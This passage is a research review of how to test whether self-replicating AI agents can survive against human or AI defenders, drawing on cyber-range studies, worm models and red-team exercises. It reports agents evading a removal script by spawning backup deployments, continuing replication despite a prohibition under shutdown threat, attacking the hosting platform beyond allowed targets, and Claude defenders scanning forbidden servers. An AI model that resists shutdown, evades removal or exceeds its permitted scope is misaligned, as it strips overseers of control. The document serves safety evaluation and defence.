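In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a laboratory tests a group of 16 agents. The group succeeds in 10% of its attempts to add members but would need 20% to make up for its losses, so it shrinks. If each doubling of the group cuts the remaining failures by about 2.4%, the same agents become self-sustaining once the group reaches about 463. Extrapolating from the test of 16 would therefore give the wrong result for a group that large. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical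 problem, but its published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16.

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that this is a toy theory, and nobody knows whether real agents have such a threshold. They assume that the chance of losing an agent doesn't depend on group size, though they mention that larger groups might be easier to detect. If 463 agents are much easier to detect than 16, the extra losses could cancel the benefit of cooperation. The outcome depends on the removal rate, which Crawley and Tanaka list among the quantities researchers should measure.

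### Comparison with computer worms

Researchers have used models like this for decades to study ordinary viruses and worms. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) found that only a small fraction of known computer viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold for an epidemic. Since all of those viruses could copy themselves, this is the best precedent for doubting that laboratory replication predicts survival, although the viruses couldn't change their methods when they failed.

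Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, prove the same threshold for worms that probe random internet addresses. Such a worm is certain to die out if and only if each infected machine infects at most one other on average. Their example is Code Red, which infected about 360,000 machines in 2001. Roughly one internet address in 11,930 was vulnerable, so a machine that can probe only 10,000 addresses infects fewer than one other on average. With that cap, they calculate a 99% chance that the worm would have reached fewer than 360 machines. The cap is a passive defence that works without anyone detecting the worm. It would do much less against an agent that reads a company's list of servers and contacts only a few of them.

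Removal hardly mattered during the Code Red outbreak. According to *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, the worm spread in 14 hours, while most of the affected machines took 16 days to get a patch. They therefore used a model with no removal and studied how to block the worm's traffic instead. Their simulations suggested that a defence would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the paths across the internet. They thought the older threshold results were mostly irrelevant to worms, because worms spread much faster than anyone could remove them.

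The threshold may matter again for AI agents, because so far they spread more slowly than older worms. Guan and colleagues' worm spread over days, which gives a competent response team time to act. For such a worm, b and d could be of similar size, so a small change in either could decide whether it keeps spreading or dies out. If agents became much faster, the older worm research suggests that human responders could no longer act in time.

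Chance also strongly affects the early stages of an outbreak. In 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red, Moore and colleagues found that the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but the share reached 80% in the five worst outbreaks. They advise against designing a defence for the average outbreak, because such a defence would fail regularly.

### Why the test needs an opponent

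An undefended test gives at most an upper limit on b for the targets in question, because a defender can slow an agent down but will rarely help it copy itself. The limit holds only if the agent performed as well as it could. A better harness, a stealthier approach, or a prompt telling the agent that someone was hunting it could raise the limit.

Survival depends on b, d, and how each side adapts to the other. The table shows that the same b can lead to rapid growth or extinction, depending on whether copies last a day or an hour. If the defenders find a shared password, d can jump for every copy at once. If the agent notices that machines with busy GPUs keep disappearing, it may start running its copies only at night.

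The last premise, that these quantities can be measured only against an opponent, is the most open to dispute. Statistics from real incidents provide some evidence about d, though mostly for stealthy human intruders. Researchers could also plant an inactive replica on a company's network and time how long the security team takes to find it, which would be much cheaper than a complete test. But the security team is an opponent, so this trial supports the premise more than it undermines it. It also doesn't test adaptation, because an inactive copy can't move when the search gets close.

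If the premises hold, success without defenders doesn't show that an agent would survive against them. Failure without defenders is much more informative. An agent that rarely manages to copy itself when nobody interferes will have a low R against almost any defender, so undefended tests remain an easy way to rule agents out. They become less useful once most leading models pass.

### Objections

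A test with defenders could show which defenses most reduce an agent's survival. Faster detection, better passwords and an agreement with a model company about blocking accounts all reduce it, but defenders can't learn from an undefended test which of these to spend money on. Developers also now give much less weight to undefended success as a warning. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a threshold for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Still, building a realistic defended test takes months, and a developer who waits for the result may act too late, which is a good reason to start taking precautions before then.

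A more serious worry is that one blue team's victory would give false reassurance. The team may be unusually good, or the agent may have held back because it recognised the test. Many networks on the internet also have worse defences. Matta and colleagues show that when a threat grows at different rates across a network, the part where it grows fastest eventually determines the total. Similarly, an agent that good teams always defeat could persist on unmaintained machines and keep sending copies from there to everyone else.

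This objection is right that a single blue team victory proves only that one team beat one agent under the stated conditions. That is a reason to test against several teams, including weak ones, and to publish removal times along with the verdict. A blue team defeat is easier to interpret, because if an agent outlasts a strong team that knows what to look for, most ordinary companies would presumably do no better.

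Defenders are improving too, and they can use AI agents of their own. An agent that survives this year's blue team might be easy to evict next year, so a single alarming result could exaggerate the danger. A reassuring result could likewise understate it, because agents will also improve. Tests are still worth running, but their results may not stay valid for long. To separate the two trends, researchers could keep an automated defender unchanged for a few years and run each new agent against both that defender and the latest one.

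### How much a few runs can show

Defended tests are expensive, so researchers will tend to run few of them. Suppose an agent fails to survive in any of 20 runs. If its true survival rate were 14%, this would still happen about one time in 20, so the result can't rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a survival.

An agent that never copies itself in a test might still be able to spread. GPT-5.1 produced no working copy in 85 accepted runs without defenders, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.5%. At that rate, the population would grow if copies lasted longer than about 22 hours, which they would on many real networks. This assumes that the copies are as capable as the original and that there is a steady supply of easy targets.

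Researchers can learn more from a small number of runs if they log when each copy appeared, when it disappeared and how many copies it made, rather than only whether any survived. They can then estimate b and d separately, even from runs that the defenders won. If R is close to 1, they need to follow about 200 copies to estimate it to within 0.2. A few large runs could provide that many, but copies in the same run face the same defenders and often survive or disappear together, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 independent copies would.

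Running a test for longer does more to capture rare events than adding copies does. If common-cause removal has a 10% chance of happening each day, a three-day test has a 73% chance of containing no such event. Short tests will therefore tend to miss one of the defenders' most powerful measures. Testers could include it deliberately, for instance by having the model company block the agent's account on the second day, and then record what is left.

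The number of defending teams also limits what a test can show. Twenty runs against the same blue team, which will have learned the agent's habits by the tenth, reveal a good deal about that team but much less about others. Four runs against each of five teams would support a broader conclusion for the same number of runs.

### Failure to avoid shutdown as evidence of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One proposal bases part of such a case on an agent's failure to avoid shutdown. An agent acting alone outside its developer's control usually needs time to gather money and computers before it can do large-scale damage. It is unlikely to get that time if it can't keep running while competent people try to stop it.

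The argument is fairly strong for this kind of threat, and it doesn't require predicting what the agent would do once free. But it doesn't cover an agent inside an AI company, which can sabotage work or leak data with the access it already has, without surviving anywhere else. It also doesn't cover attacks that take minutes, because evicting the agent the next day would be too late. Finally, it doesn't cover a person who keeps releasing new copies.

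A convincing case would need much better evidence than 20 lost runs. It would have to show that R stays below 1, even at the upper end of its margin of error, against defenders no better than those the agent would meet outside the test. The test would need a harness that brings out the agent's full ability and populations as large as those the developer runs. The developer would also have to repeat the testing for each new model, since b could easily double between releases.

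## Cyber ranges with automated defenders

The easiest opponent to add to a test is a program that removes copies of the agent on a schedule. A harder opponent is a second AI agent that watches the network and chooses how to respond. Researchers have built tests with each, but so far they have tested replicating agents only against the scheduled program, and AI defenders only against agents that hack but don't replicate.

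### A script that removes copies

The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test with a scripted opponent. The test ran on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. A Kubernetes "deployment" keeps a set number of copies of a program running. The agent's instructions described it as a service on the cluster and told it to keep that service available. Meanwhile, an automated process kept lowering the number of copies in the agent's deployment.

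An agent can raise the number of copies again, but this only works until the process next lowers it. The agent can also create a new deployment under another name, which the process leaves alone. In one successful run, the agent first raised its number of copies to 11. When the number kept falling, the agent used a single command to create a second deployment with the same name plus "-backup", then checked that the new copy was ready.

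Starting a copy was much easier than moving it to a separate deployment where it would last. Of the 21 model variants tested, nine started a new copy in at least 90% of runs, but only seven ever completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed it most often, in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%. OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in every run but never completed the move. Qwen-2.5-72B never completed it either, and in one run it kept resetting its old deployment to nine copies while the process kept shrinking it. The rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

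Some agents made more copies than they needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once created a stable new deployment, saw that the old one was still shrinking and created another. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded three copies in 80% of runs but completed the move in only 20%. Extra copies had no downside against this script, but they would give a defender more to notice.

The script checked only the original deployment. In the successful run, the new copy used the same stored software image as the old one, so a slightly better script could have found it by listing every deployment with that image. The agent might then have changed the image, picked a less obvious name or left the cluster. A fixed script can't test whether an agent would adapt in these ways. Stealth also doesn't help the agent, because the script removes copies on the same schedule whether the agent is quiet or noisy.

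The result is better evidence of capability than of any inclination to survive. The agents had instructions to keep a service running and permission to create deployments, and a conscientious human administrator might have acted the same way. The copies stayed on one cluster, and the copies of Claude and GPT-4o can't have included the model weights. The newest models tested came out in May 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

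Two related tests put agents under pressure from operating conditions. In the first version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the agent had to keep a service running under heavy demand, and the task didn't mention replication. Resource limits made some models copy themselves less, while a threat of shutdown could make them resume even after a prohibition. A defender may therefore affect how often an agent tries to replicate, as well as how long its copies last. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a similar evaluation of more than 20 agents on realistic operational tasks and reports widespread, significant replication risks. It combines its measures into one risk score, which helps compare models but doesn't give a survival time or removal rate.

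### AI agents as defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues replaced the script with an AI agent. In their April 2026 study, they tested hacking and defence but did not ask any agent to copy itself.

The defending agent starts with a map of the network, the administrator passwords and access to monitoring software that collects the machines' logs. It checks the logs and the network traffic at intervals. If it sees signs of an intrusion, it can add firewall rules, stop suspicious processes, change passwords, isolate a machine or set up decoys. A language model chooses among these responses, so the defence differs from run to run. The attacking agent gets only an address or a range of addresses and has to discover everything else.

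The study used three kinds of network. The simplest were commercial training labs from Hack The Box, where outsiders can't install a defender. The study used these labs to check that the attacker was competent. On a lab with 15 machines, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove an agent got in. One team of Opus agents captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions.

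The next tier was MHBench, an open platform with networks of 2 to 30 machines and one-hour sessions. The two most realistic networks came from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. One had about 20 machines and imitated a technology company, and the other had about 15 and imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. On both, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

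Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work.

| Network | Defender | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | Either model, on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| MHBench, 6 machines | Either model, covering all machines | 6 of 6 flags | None |
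| MHBench, 30 machines | Either model, on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Either model, covering all machines | 20 of 30 flags | None |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines | 6 machines |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 11 machines |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines | None |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines | None |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the effect as a fall in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% matches a result on the enterprise network, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without one. The range fairly describes the better defences, but it leaves out worse results from the same study. With a defender on only one machine, the attacker still got two-thirds of the flags on the small MHBench network and as many as 21 of 30 on the large one. When alias2-mini defended the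 enterprise network, the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

### How the defenders won and lost

The zeros on MHBench are less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse all traffic by default, which made every server unreachable to customers and staff as well as intruders. The defenders' score was the share of flags they protected, with no penalty for an outage. alias2-mini captured no flags on MHBench as an attacker but matched Opus as a defender, which suggests that blocking all traffic required little skill.

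On the small network, a defender on a single machine secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through a second server with the same security hole. Much the same could happen if a defender removed one copy of an agent but left the other machines unchanged.

The enterprise network test is a better example of a contest between attacker and defender. The Opus defender changed all the domain passwords, which control access across the company's Windows network, and blocked the attacker's address. But it did not change the default passwords on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in there and searched the logs, which contained the defender's own commands, including a new administrator password that the attacker used to take over the domain. The attack took about 12 hours, compared with 4 without a defender.

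The same defence would have slowed the rate at which a replicating agent produced new copies. But once the attacker could read the defender's logs, it could also have seen which copies the defender was about to remove.

The smaller defender noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, but it then changed no domain passwords. Four hours in, it disabled password login on its own machine without setting up another way to log in, which locked it out for the rest of the exercise.

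On the military network, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it at the firewalls and mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying forged addresses and an indirect route through a remote-access tool, but took no machines. The attacker also took no machines when it faced the smaller defender, but that defender deserved much less credit. It put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The network's existing passive defences, strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, kept the attacker out.

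Most of these results come from a single run per setting. The attacker captured 21 flags against one defender, one more than without any defence, which gives some idea of how much runs vary by chance. Although instructed to be stealthy, the attacker scanned the network and guessed passwords so often that the monitoring software raised thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates how well the defenders would detect a real intruder.

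They also argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult, because better models improve the defender as well as the attacker. This is plausible, but changing defenders make scores from different years hard to compare. If attackers win half their runs in both 2026 and 2028, the 2028 attacker could still be far more dangerous.

### Five imitated hacking groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 more runs on the same enterprise and military networks, to test whether AI agents could imitate known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators. Opus 4.6 again played the attacker, with instructions based on the documented habits of five groups. Four have names beginning with APT, for "advanced persistent threat", and the fifth is North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each imitated group attacked each network once against each defender model,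 for about five and a half hours. These runs also tested hacking and defence rather than replication.

The table gives the number of machines on which the attacker gained full control.

| Network and defender | APT28 | APT29 | APT41 | APT44 | Lazarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Enterprise, alias2-mini | 12 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
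| Military, alias2-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The attackers compromised 2 to 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the enterprise network. On the military network, they compromised none in nine runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended.

Balassone and colleagues describe the split between the networks as having no exceptions, but that depends partly on how they labelled two similar results. They count a run as a compromise if the attacker takes over the domain or spreads to at least three machines. The attacker imitating APT44 took two machines on each network, against different defenders. They scored the enterprise run as a win for the attacker, although the defender had confined it to the two firewalls, and the military run as a marginal win for the defender. Even so, the difference between the networks is far too large for those two labels to explain.

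### Why the military network held

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won. The military network keeps its two organisations behind separate firewalls, so an attacker who reaches the outer mail servers can't easily go further. Some of the runs support this. One attacker found a valid mail password, but the firewalls stopped it there. Another mapped about 40 machines through a badly secured remote-access service but couldn't break into any of them.

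But passwords explain at least part of the result. The enterprise network has seven segments and the military network has six, although Balassone and colleagues call the enterprise network flat. The enterprise network's internal barriers failed because attackers could take over the firewalls with passwords that came with the set-up. Results also varied widely within the enterprise network, even though its layout never changed. When the Opus defender changed the domain passwords in advance, the imitation of APT29 took over only three machines and the imitation of APT44 only two. The imitation of Lazarus found an original password on Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing machines remotely, and took over eight machines in 84 minutes. Balassone and colleagues call changing the passwords on security tools the most effective defensive action in all 20 runs, which is hard to reconcile with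 layout as the only cause.

The time limit is another possible explanation. In the earlier study, an attacker without any opposition needed about 4 hours to take over the enterprise network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, for the military one. Its first session on the military network lasted just over 4 hours and reached only three machines. A limit of five and a half hours is therefore enough for the enterprise network but too short for the military one, even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. But the unopposed attacker made its big advance on the military network when it eventually cracked a shared administrator password, which gave it access to six more machines. Attackers that are stuck after five hours may therefore still make progress if they are given more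 time.

The defenders probably mattered least on the military network. In one run, alias2-mini never noticed the attacker, which still got nowhere.

Working barriers and better passwords probably slowed the attackers enough that they ran out of time. These runs can't show how much each factor contributed, because the two networks differ in all of these ways at once. Running ten attacks on each doesn't fix this, since there are still only two networks. Researchers could separate the causes by putting factory passwords on the military network, removing them from the enterprise network and running both without a defender for the same five and a half hours.

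Early detection didn't predict a good outcome for the defender. The fastest detection on the enterprise network came after eight minutes, in the run where the attacker went on to take all 12 machines, including the defender's own. The time until the first alert could therefore be a poor guide to how long a replicating agent's copies last, because the defender also has to respond effectively.

In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor and sent their own commands through it. This matters even more for replication, because a tool that lets a defender remove an agent from every machine at once could also let the agent install itself on all of them.

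### Who ran these tests

Both studies come largely from Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools and supplies alias2-mini to governments. Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which provided the two larger networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes ranges with AI defenders as "the only viable mechanism" for keeping national defence algorithms from falling behind attackers. *Synthetic APTs* nonetheless declares no competing interests.

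The researchers published embarrassing details about their own product, such as the lockout, which makes the individual results easier to trust. Their summaries deserve more caution, because both the 0% to 55% range and the repeated description of alias2-mini as a competent defender favour what the companies sell. *Synthetic APTs* has a few authors from outside the two companies, at a university in Austria and a laboratory in South Korea, but a repeat by a team with no ties to either company would be worth more than ten more runs by the original team.

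### Laboratory defenders and commercial products

The defenders in these ranges relied on open-source tools such as Wazuh and Velociraptor. Many companies instead buy endpoint detection and response software, which runs on each machine and monitors it for suspicious behaviour. The leading products now also cut off accounts or machines automatically. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested how much difference this makes.

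One study used eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated tool that companies hire to probe their own networks. Between attacks, an AI agent read the results and changed some of the product's security settings. The study tested two such agents, one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco. The agents themselves never responded to an intruder during an attack. The study covered 20 attacks over nine days and, like the others, tested hacking and defence.

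Microsoft's automation made most of the recorded blocks in seven of the eight trials. The settings the agents chose accounted for only 1.8% of blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7% in the Cisco trials. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the product logs some blocks by these settings only once an hour. Crediting every block to the AI agents would still greatly overstate their role in stopping the attacker.

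This suggests that laboratory defenders may lack a protection that many companies already have. An agent that survives on a range defended with open-source tools might do worse against a commercial product. But the many blocks don't show that the product evicted the attacker. It repeatedly restricted one account, the attacker's first foothold, and left almost every other account the attacker used unrestricted, including an administrator's.

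Commercial products also make experiments harder to repeat. In two attacks run two days apart with the same settings, the number of automated blocks rose from 111 to 991. Anyone who had tested a different agent each day could have mistaken this for a large difference between the agents.

Part of the problem was that the product kept a record of earlier attacks. Unresolved alerts raised its estimate of the risk to each machine, and it then shut down later attacks so quickly that several runs produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush began clearing the alerts between runs, which makes sense when the runs need to be independent. But a record of earlier attacks also helps a defender against an agent that comes back, so a replication test should clear it between runs but never during one.

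The product's logs are a poor source for working out when a copy was removed. For some rules, the recorded blocks were typically 8 to 24 minutes away from the attacker's matching action. A rule meant to catch the theft of passwords from memory fired 55 times, mostly in response to ordinary Windows activity. To measure how long a copy lasted, researchers would need their own record of when it started and stopped.

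Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero and benefits when companies doubt their defences. The result doesn't make their own defending agents look good, though, and most of it concerns problems that any team using such a product would face. The result comes from one product, one attacker and one small network, so the exact shares probably won't apply elsewhere.

### The hardest range had no defender

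The Astra models succeeded on the Zero Energy range in 2026, but nobody was defending its network, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker network from AISI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026).

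Experts had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Now that both models succeed every time, the success rate can't distinguish them or measure improvement in the next model. Adding a defender would make the network harder to attack without another five months of construction. This is a good reason to add AI defenders to ranges, and it doesn't depend on anything Alias Robotics has published.

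It is hard to predict how the Astra models would have done against a defender. On the military network, Opus blocked its attacker after 48 minutes, and a defender that quick would have plenty of time to respond to a five-hour attack. But that attacker was much weaker than the Astra models, and on the enterprise network Opus took two hours to notice the attacker and never contained it.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have improved more at breaking in than at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting security holes. On evading detection it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The jump from complete failure to complete success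 on Zero Energy may therefore overstate agents' progress on monitored networks. However, isolated evasion tasks are only a rough guide because they don't include an opponent that changes its methods.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two organisations probably mean different things by hardening, which would explain why AISI's result seems to contradict this. Zero Energy had strong controls but, like most large networks, still contained attack routes that its builders hadn't noticed.

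### What a replication range would need

None of these tests ran a replicating agent against a defender that adapts. The existing ranges would need several changes to do so, starting with machines that can hold a copy of the agent. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the attacker and the defender worked from machines with 8 gigabytes of memory and 41 gigabytes of disk space. The weights of the larger Qwen model would take up almost three times that disk space.

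A replication range would need some machines with GPUs and many without, so that the agent has to search for suitable ones and the defender can decide which to watch. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, ten machines that can each run a smaller Qwen model would cost about $1,700 to $3,400 for a week. Copies of the harness alone need much less hardware, but somebody has to act as the model company so that the defender can ask it to revoke the key. Separate runs for the two kinds of copy would make the results easier to interpret.

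The researchers would also have to count the copies without relying on either agent's account. They could frequently inspect each virtual machine from outside and send any suspected copy a small task to check that it still works. If copies last two hours on average and the removal rate is constant, hourly inspections would miss about 21% of them, because they appear and disappear between checks. Inspections every five minutes would miss about 2%. Without frequent checks, the population would seem to reproduce more slowly than it does, and the copies would seem to last longer.

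The defender must be able to evict the agent by stopping copies, rebuilding machines and changing passwords, and the run must continue afterwards so that the agent can try to return. The defender must also keep the company working. Otherwise, it could win by making every server unreachable, as the MHBench defenders did. Simulated staff and customers could use the network throughout, and the researchers could report hours of outage alongside the number of surviving copies.

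In some runs, researchers should start the defender after the agent is already inside the network. Balassone and colleagues gave the defender a 30-minute head start in every defended run on the CYBER RANGES networks, and they acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who was already inside. Researchers should also run the same agent for the same length of time without a defender. Otherwise, they might credit the defender with stopping an agent that was too slow to take over the network anyway, as may have happened on the military network.

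Long runs test the harness as well as the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that in sessions of more than eight hours, the attacker's conversation grew too long for the model to handle. The harness then summarised it and lost some passwords and earlier discoveries, so the agent repeated work. A week-long replication test would need better memory, or a copy might fail because it had lost the information it needed to get into the next machine.

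The range also has to withstand attacks from the agent being tested. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some attackers that were blocked by defenders attacked the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, on a computer that both agents shared. The researchers responded by putting the agents on separate machines and telling the attacker which systems were off limits. Written limits are a weak barrier, and a replicating agent that ignored them could place a copy on the host platform, where the defender couldn't reach it and the test wouldn't count it. The platform would therefore need technical barriers that don't depend on the agent following instructions.

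A first defended replication test could extend Guan and colleagues' set-up, which already has a worm, an isolated network for it to spread across and a way to inspect every machine. Researchers would need to add an AI defender with the powers that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave theirs, and some simulated staff who need the servers to stay up.

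## Exercises with human defenders

An AI defender can react within seconds, but on most networks people still decide which alerts are real and how to respond. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automating those decisions, describes this arrangement as sound when attackers moved at human speed. It cites figures that intruders now take an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Copying a large model usually takes longer, so a human team might still catch a replicating agent before it has made many copies. No published exercise appears to test this, but security teams already run exercises that could be adapted to do so.

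### Roles, rules and records

An exercise sets a red team of attackers against a blue team of defenders, while a third group builds the network, keeps score and enforces the rules. In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of eight students defend a network against security professionals for two days while keeping a simulated business running. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), an account by one of the attackers, reports that at the western regional round in March 2026 the organisers kept sending the defenders office tasks and scored them on whether their services stayed up. A team that blocked all traffic, as the AI defenders on MHBench did, would lose points under this scoring.

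The rules of engagement set out which machines and methods are off limits, and referees can halt play if someone breaks the rules. Anthropic entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents as defenders in the regional round. These agents started scanning the attackers' own servers, which the rules forbade, and the organisers had to speak to the Claude team. A replicating agent might ignore a warning, so its referees would also need a switch outside the network that freezes every machine at once.

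Both sides keep timestamped logs so that the organisers can reconstruct what happened. The attackers' log is especially useful because it includes intrusions the defenders may have missed.

### Locked Shields and TIBER-EU

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) has organised Locked Shields every year since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the 2026 exercise involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations. Over two days, 16 teams defended a fictional country's power grids, 5G networks and other systems against about 8,000 attacks. They also had to handle legal questions, digital forensics and public communication.

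A replication test could also give many teams the same scenario, which would show whether one team's success was unusual. The legal and communication tasks would be useful too, because someone has to decide whether to shut down an infected server that customers depend on.

However, Locked Shields can't show how long unsuspecting defenders take to notice an intruder. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports that participants had a training and familiarisation phase from 13 to 21 April, just before the two exercise days. Two days would also be too short to test some agents, since Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of its network.

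TIBER-EU, a European scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, addresses both of these gaps. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme is similar. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), hired attackers target a firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks without its security staff knowing. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and this team can halt the attack at any time. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for control teams also requires them to have ways of finding out what the defenders are doing.

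If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal machine, and log the help. This would be valuable in a replication test, where an agent that fails to leave its first machine would otherwise waste a week of an expensive team's time. Researchers could use an assisted run to measure how fast the defenders remove copies, but not how fast the agent makes them without help.

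After the attack, the red team has four weeks to write its report. The blue team then matches its actions to the attackers' steps, and the two teams go through the whole test together. The clean-up rules also suit replicating agents, because they call for kill switches that limit a tool's scope and lifetime, and for procedures in case a backup contains malicious software from the test. A firm that restored such a backup months later could bring back a replica it thought it had removed.

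Releasing a replicating agent on a bank's live systems would be much riskier than a normal TIBER-EU test. Researchers could instead use TIBER-EU's procedures on a closed range.

### Human teams against AI-assisted attackers

The best public evidence on how human defenders cope with AI-assisted attackers comes from the student competition's national final in April 2026, though the final did not test replication. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes professionals who gave their agents specific tasks and watched for serious mistakes. One agent was supposed to install malicious software on the defenders' machines but started installing it on its operator's computer. An all-Claude defending team came seventh of 11.

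*Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) describes how the same attacker used a set of Claude agents against one of the student teams. The students were the first to find malware that the attackers had planted on every team's network, and they removed it before the attackers could activate it. They also repeatedly forced the attackers to rebuild an important form of access, but they never finished the password resets that would have ended it permanently, so it worked again on the second day. When the competition ended, the students still hadn't discovered the attackers' hidden access to eight machines.

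This is one attacker's account of their own tool, and a person directed the agents throughout. Still, it plausibly shows how a good team might fail against a replicating agent. The students removed one threat completely but missed others, and a single surviving copy could be enough for a replicating agent to start spreading again.

In an informal comparison during the regional round, four of the eight student volunteers on the red team used the AI tool and four didn't. Qweary calls the difference in output immense, although some of the students had trouble with the tool. The volunteers may have differed in skill, and four people per group is too few to average that out.

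Military exercises have started to use agents as well. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that NATO's centre added them to its offensive training in November. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise that month with OpenAI's help. Such exercises could produce useful evidence with little extra effort if the organisers published how long defenders took to remove each intrusion.

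### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent can survive for five days against a company's security team. They build a closed network of 50 virtual machines, ten of them with GPUs, and simulate the staff and customers who use it. The agent runs on an open-weight model and starts on one machine. It is told to keep a working copy running somewhere else until Friday evening, and each copy must include both the weights and the harness. Because the agent is told to replicate, the exercise measures its capability but provides little evidence about its propensity to replicate.

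Eight people defend the network. Five days is a practical length for a small exercise. The State of Maryland (2026) describes one held in Tallinn from 17 to 21 May, in which US soldiers defended simulated power and rail networks against a red team from the Estonian Defence Forces.

Defenders on a closed range are hard to surprise because they know they are in an exercise. The researchers could hire the team for a month of routine security work and release the agent without warning in one of those weeks. A cheaper option is to tell the team only that the network may have an intruder, and to include some weeks without one.

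On Wednesday, the referees tell the team that the intruder is an AI agent that copies itself, and hand over a sample of its files. Besides searching for those files, the team might try to mislead the agent. At the regional round, the attackers sent the Claude defenders a message hinting that some of the defenders' files were compromised, and the defenders began shutting down their own services. If removal speeds up after Wednesday, the cause could be the new information or two days of practice. Giving some teams the information on Monday would help separate the two effects.

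The team has a commercial detection product and can isolate machines, rebuild them and change passwords. Referees play the cloud provider and other outside organisations, and answer requests with realistic delays. Every team should also get the same AI help, because its effect could be large. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a representative of NATO's centre who called language models a "massive force multiplier" for attackers and defenders alike. But AI help can also reveal to attackers what defenders are doing. At the regional round, each student team received $100 worth of Claude use, and one attacker stole the access keys and read every team's conversations with the model.

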